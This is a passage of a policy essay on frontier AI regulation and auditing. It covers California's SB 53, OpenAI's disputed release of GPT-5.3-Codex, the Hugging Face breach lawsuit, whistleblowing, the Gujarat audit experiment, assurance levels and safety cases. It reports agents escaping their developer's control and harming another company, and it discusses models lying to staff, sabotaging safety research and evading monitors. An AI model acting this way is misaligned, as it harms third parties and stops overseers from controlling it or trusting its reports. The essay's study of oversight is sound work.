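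None of the three state laws required such a review in 2026. Anthropic deserves credit for letting METR see unflattering material and publish an unflattering judgement. The developers with the most to hide are less likely to allow this.

### The first alleged breach of a published framework

The first public test of SB 53's requirement that companies follow their own frameworks came in February 2026, within weeks of the law taking effect, when OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model the company had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards at that level to prevent a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI appeared to have released the model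 without those safeguards.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the model's system card. The company believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement, but acknowledged it had no definitive way to measure it.

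Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode found nothing ambiguous in the wording. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove its claim about autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It added that if the framework was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before release.

On the last point the critics seem to be right. A company that explains its rule in the document announcing a release is interpreting that rule when it has most to gain from a lenient reading. It is less clear whether OpenAI broke the law. If the autonomy condition was in the framework all along, OpenAI followed its plan, but if OpenAI added it in the system card, it arguably changed the framework and should have published the change with a justification. Even on OpenAI's reading, nobody could settle whether the model met the condition,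 because no agreed test of long-range autonomy existed.

The complaint was possible only because OpenAI had written something fairly specific. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little.

The Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. That is normal for a prosecutor, but it meant other developers could not learn from the case what the law requires of them. In *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, Hirst and Hossain describe the office's plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", who would be useful in a dispute about indirect tests.

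Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face breach and similar incidents. The title page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. According to *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026), Bonta wants financial penalties and court-ordered changes to the company's practices. He argues that OpenAI endangered the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

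These older laws let Bonta challenge the conduct itself, whereas SB 53 mostly covers whether a company reported properly and followed its plan. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies and that it misled the public by saying it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. If he wins on those points, developers will have a reason to make their safety claims more accurate or more vague.

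### Employees as a check on the reports

Some of the most revealing information about OpenAI came from insiders. The Iowa Attorney General and the other signatories cite a Reuters report in which four people familiar with OpenAI's training practices said that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from many simultaneous tests. The report also described earlier tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected. This bears on whether OpenAI should have foreseen the breach, a question METR and Redwood had agreed not to investigate.

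SB 53 is supposed to give such people a safer route than talking to a journalist, but the protection is limited. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, but a court can grant only an injunction and legal fees, according to *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (Regulatory Oversight, 2025). That may be poor compensation for a senior researcher with a large shareholding in the company who loses their career. The 15 Attorneys General separately demanded in their letter that OpenAI not punish anyone for whistleblowing.

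It is not publicly known whether anyone has used the SB 53 route. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that the Attorney General must produce yearly anonymised summaries of employees' reports from January 2027. The California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts both employees' reports and companies' incident reports from the state's public records law. Confidentiality protects employees and makes reporting more likely, but it also means that a report can't directly correct a misleading system card, because an official has to be persuaded first.

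Other employees have resigned publicly. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026) quotes him calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

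Robinson's verdict deserves weight because few people knew better how those reports compared with what happened inside the company. But a regulator can't do much with a judgement about culture. It would need to know that a particular test was not run, or that a manager overruled a particular warning. Departing employees may not know of any such incidents, or confidentiality agreements may prevent them from disclosing what they know.

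In October Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded employees to leave the frontier companies altogether. Resignations may put pressure on the companies, but they also leave fewer people inside who would notice a broken promise and report it.

According to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), Wiener and legislators from New York and Illinois called on the leading companies in early September to agree on an industry-wide safety pact, and described the agents' behaviour as "a warning shot to us all". The pact would add voluntary promises to the three states' frontier AI reporting laws, which were the only ones in the country.

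### How much can be learned from a few cases

Case reports are good at exposing gaps in disclosure. One example is enough to prove that a developer can lose control of its models, fail to notice, harm another company and still not have to report anything under SB 53. METR needed only one risk report to show that the public version of such a report can give a better impression than the full evidence supports.

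Case reports are bad at showing how common such problems are. The complaint's opening account doesn't give the total number of test runs, and eighty losses of control would be much more alarming in 1,000 runs than in ten million. The known cases are also unrepresentative. Hugging Face, a technology company, could spot an intruder and publish a technical report about it, but a small business might never have noticed the same intruder. OpenAI's record may look worse than its rivals' partly because it has published more and because more people have investigated it.

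Official figures won't solve this soon, because California's yearly incident summaries will cover only incidents that reach the state's threshold. The Hugging Face breach would not count, so the state could report zero critical incidents for a year in which one developer lost control of its agents more than 80 times.

The cases also can't show what would have happened without the law. OpenAI disclosed the July breach although SB 53 did not require it to. It might have done so without the law, because Hugging Face had already gone public about it and the FBI knew. Or its lawyers may have thought silence was more dangerous because the law bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

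## Outside checks on what companies report

In most countries, a factory that needs an environmental audit chooses and pays the auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when the factory does neither. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to commission a yearly audit. The rules looked strict, since the state could close a plant that submitted no audit and disqualify an auditor who filed a false one.

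The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on 473 plants in two industrial regions. About half kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
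- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched these back-checks earned more.

At plants under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of airborne particle readings were within the legal limit, but back-checks at the same plants found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. The plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that typically cost about 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors probably never took the measurements.

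Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal under the old system and about 5% under the new one. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the plants that hadn't hired them, so the improvement didn't come from finding better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as a 28% cut. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group enlarge the estimate. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though the researchers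 had other evidence that those readings were genuine.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. It also took place in a state that acted on bad reports. In the year before it began, the regulator had cut off water or electricity at about one plant in ten. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015.

### Who hires the AI auditor

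An auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient, even if its fee doesn't depend on the result. Suppose an AI auditor charges $1 million a year and expects to keep a client for five years. If a harsh first report loses the client, the auditor gives up $4 million in future fees. Illinois bars fees that depend on the result, but each developer will still retain its own auditor, as the law firm Cooley explains. The companies that promised the White House they would hire outside auditors will also choose their own.

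In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for progress by the end of 2026 on payment models that don't make auditors financially dependent on the companies they audit. A state could copy Gujarat by assigning the auditors itself and paying them from a levy on developers. New York already charges developers a levy to fund its AI office.

Back-checks are harder to copy for AI. In Gujarat, a second engineer could measure the same chimney and show that the first auditor's reading was wrong. A second auditor of an AI company can rerun a test or reread a decision record, but can't measure a model's overall risk and compare the result with the first auditor's figure.

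### What an AI auditor can establish today

Auditors with access and patience could check whether a developer followed its own safety framework, and they would not need new science to do it. They would read release records, interview staff and check logs to see whether the company ran the tests it had promised, what the scores were and whether the required safeguard was working on the day of release.

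Judging whether a developer's tests support its claims is harder. Checking the scores is routine, since an auditor can repeat a sample of the tests. Suppose, though, that a company says its model can't help a novice make a weapon because it scored only 40% on a biology test. The auditor can confirm the 40%, but whether it supports the claim depends on how well the test predicts what a novice could do with the model, and nobody has established that.

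The hardest question for an auditor is whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Answering it requires a credible estimate of the risk and a limit to compare it with, and none of the three state laws sets a limit. METR's verdict on Anthropic's July risk report was a best guess for much the same reason. Without a mature science of testing, auditors can fully answer only whether a company followed its framework. That is still worth checking, because without outside verification SB 53 may catch only fairly egregious violations, as the advocacy group ARI argues.

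### Four levels of assurance

The certainty of even a simple finding depends on what the auditor saw. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how thorough the audit was.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor sees | What the audit can find | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in the documents | Differences between documents and practice |
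| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, logs, decision records and staff from several teams | Sloppy work; cherry-picked test results | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Everything, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to cheat |

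They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought only level 1 was achievable immediately. They expected level 2 to become feasible by mid-2026, and levels 3 and 4 in 2027 at the earliest, if companies and governments invested in the necessary tools. The cost estimates are very rough guesses, but $1 million is only 0.2% of revenue even for a company at the state laws' $500 million threshold.

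Outsiders have often had less access than this. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), three researchers carried out the only external investigation of the Hugging Face breach, spending six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved.

### How much access an auditor needs

Companies resist giving auditors access to a model's internals because it could expose trade secrets. Goyal and colleagues measured what auditors gain from that access. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the target model each auditor could access, how many queries it could make and how much computing power it had.

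The answer depended on the task. When the task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04–0.10 with all but the smallest auditing networks, while access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01–0.03. This makes sense because unfair treatment appears in the model's answers, so an auditor mainly needs enough of them.

In another task, a dishonest company answered some of the auditor's queries with the model's response to a different input. The researchers scored the auditor by its chance of rating a random fake as more suspicious than a random honest answer, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. An auditor that saw only the final answers scored about 0.5 however many queries it made. Its score rose once it could see the calculations behind the answers.

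The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. Access to a model's internals and a larger set of transcripts could partly substitute for each other. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the internals scored 0.90. With 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer, it scored 0.92, and with 3,000 transcripts and the layer, it scored 0.98.

The first two tasks used small artificial models, so the exact figures won't carry over to a frontier developer's models. But the results suggest that a law shouldn't give every auditor the same access. A company that won't reveal its model's internals could offer a fairness auditor more queries instead, but extra queries can't replace that access for an auditor who suspects the company of faking the answers.

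### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power use methods like this. A company making a safety case has to explain why its practices make the system safe, not just list them.

Suppose a developer claims that a detector will alert staff in time if its model lies to them about its work. The scores in this example come from the lie detectors that Goyal and colleagues built.

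| Step in the argument | Developer's evidence | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|
| The detector can tell lies from honest replies | A score of 0.99 in testing | True for the kind of lie in the test |
| Lies in real use will resemble the lies in the test | None | A gap: detectors averaged only 0.67 on new kinds of lie |
| Staff act on the alerts | Records of ten drills | Supported, if the records are genuine |

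In a list of practices, the developer could write, "We run a lie detector on our models, and staff review its alerts." Both statements would be true, and a reader would have no reason to ask whether the detector catches new kinds of lie. The safety case reveals this gap because the developer has to explain how the test score supports the claim. The developer could then test the detector on other lies, add a second safeguard or make a weaker claim.

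Safety cases cover only the dangers that somebody thought of, and a good writer can make a weak argument look tidy. They are most useful when a hostile reader has the time and access to challenge each step. At level 2, auditors would verify most or all of a developer's safety case.

### Repairs to disclosure

Some improvements don't need an auditor. The simplest is to require companies to list every commitment they change, with the old wording, the new wording and whether the change makes the commitment stronger or weaker. Zhu proposed such a list after finding that companies fully announced only about a third of their material changes. A law could also require the list before the new version takes effect, so that a developer couldn't relax a threshold just before a release and explain it later. Officials could check the list by comparing the old and new versions.

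Test results need standard fields so that others can reproduce them. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the model and benchmark entries lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result, such as the wording of the prompt or the maximum length of the answer. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one organisation had reported a result. Where several had, their scores often differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold.

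Missing details can change what a score means. "99.4% on a maths benchmark" might refer to the whole benchmark or to one section of a 500-question version. A standard form would require the developer to specify which. Most of these results concern ordinary abilities, but a regulator could require the same fields for tests of dangerous abilities.

The third repair concerns models that developers use inside the company, often to write code or train the next model. California already requires quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but doesn't specify what information about these models a summary must contain. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a list of disclosures and give priority to four:

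- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond to them
- how the internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models
- what safeguards it uses
- what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, and how.

They suggest a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of the models changes significantly. One possible trigger for an early report is any change that invalidates the safety case, such as a new ability that would let a model evade its monitor.

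Some of this should stay confidential. Details of a monitor could help someone evade it, and figures on how a company divides its computing power could reveal an unannounced training run and push rivals to speed up. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose a short public report and a fuller private one for regulators or trusted evaluators. General methods of alignment training can usually go in the public version, because they don't reveal how to defeat a particular safeguard.

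They also think that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because the reports create a written record. But Gujarat's auditors misled even though their reports created a written record too. Private reports need more checking than public ones, because rivals and journalists can't challenge reports they never see. One outside tester, a METR employee, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities.

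### Scarce auditors, false comfort and outdated tests

There may not be enough qualified people to audit these companies. Gujarat had 42 audit firms available in the first year of its experiment. Frontier AI has far fewer, and many of its experts own shares in the companies they would have to examine. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company under audit, but would let a former employee with a narrow specialism work under someone else if the report discloses the conflict. The shortage matters less for the simplest audits. An experienced accountant or lawyer could check whether a company followed its release procedure, leaving AI specialists to examine the tests. But random assignment won't achieve much until there are more than a handful of auditors.

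A more serious objection is that an audit can reassure people who ought to be worried. Enron, for example, had an auditor while it was committing accounting fraud. The public thinks an audit rules out fraud, but auditors promise much less, a difference accountants call the "expectations gap". Someone auditing an AI company might correctly find that its flagship chatbot is well controlled but never examine a riskier internal model. The finding could also become misleading within weeks if the company gave the chatbot a new tool.

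Brundage and colleagues would require every audit report to state its scope and level, and would have certificates lapse automatically when the system changes materially. This should help professional readers more than the public, since most people will see the word "audited" and not the level. New York City's audits of hiring software show how little that word can mean. A regulator could reduce the confusion by forbidding developers to advertise an audit without saying what it didn't cover.

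Audit rules could also write today's poor tests into law. If a law named a particular benchmark, developers would train for it and auditors would keep running it after it stopped being informative. The usual answer is for the law to require testing but leave the choice of tests to auditors or a standards body. That is sensible, but if auditors use different methods, their results are harder to compare, and a company that fails can blame the method. Giving each required test an expiry date might be a reasonable compromise, because somebody would then have to argue for keeping it.

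### Turning common practice into a minimum standard

Disclosure can show a regulator which practices are ready to become compulsory. Suppose five developers report that they monitor their AI agents during tests, and auditors confirm that all five do. The regulator then requires each company to have outsiders stage 100 harmless imitation attacks and to report how many the monitor catches. If the results are 92, 88, 85, 60 and 35, the regulator knows that a minimum of 80 is achievable, because three companies already exceed it, and can give the other two a deadline to reach it.

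The order matters because a regulator that made monitoring compulsory at the start would have treated the company that catches 35 attacks the same as the one that catches 92. Requiring a result would also be better than requiring a particular monitor, because companies could then find better methods, as carmakers' suppliers did with exhaust. A fixed minimum would weaken the ratchet effect, since companies would have less reason to hide good practices.

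The evidence needed to take this step should depend on how serious a mistake would be. For procedures that take little effort, such as keeping complete logs or telling the victim of a breach promptly, it should be enough that some companies already follow them, that an auditor can check them and that an incident has shown what happens without them. The Hugging Face breach meets that last condition for live monitoring of dangerous tests, since OpenAI learned from the victim that it had lost control. Regulators could require companies to monitor such tests now, even if setting a minimum catch rate has to wait for better science.

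Regulators should require stronger evidence before making a technical method compulsory. Independent testers at more than one company should have shown that it reduces failures, including kinds of failure that its designers had not trained or tested it on. The fall from 0.99 to 0.67 in the lie-detection study shows why testing on unfamiliar kinds of failure matters. Wide adoption alone is not enough, because every developer could adopt the same useless test.

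A regulator also should not wait for a catastrophe before tightening its rules. Brundage and colleagues point out that the United States tightened its aviation rules after disasters such as the 1956 Grand Canyon crash. A law could instead set a recurring deadline, perhaps every two years, by which the regulator must make each widely used practice a minimum requirement, reject it, or say what evidence is still missing. If the regulator reported the same missing evidence twice, legislators would have good reason to ask whether anyone was collecting it.
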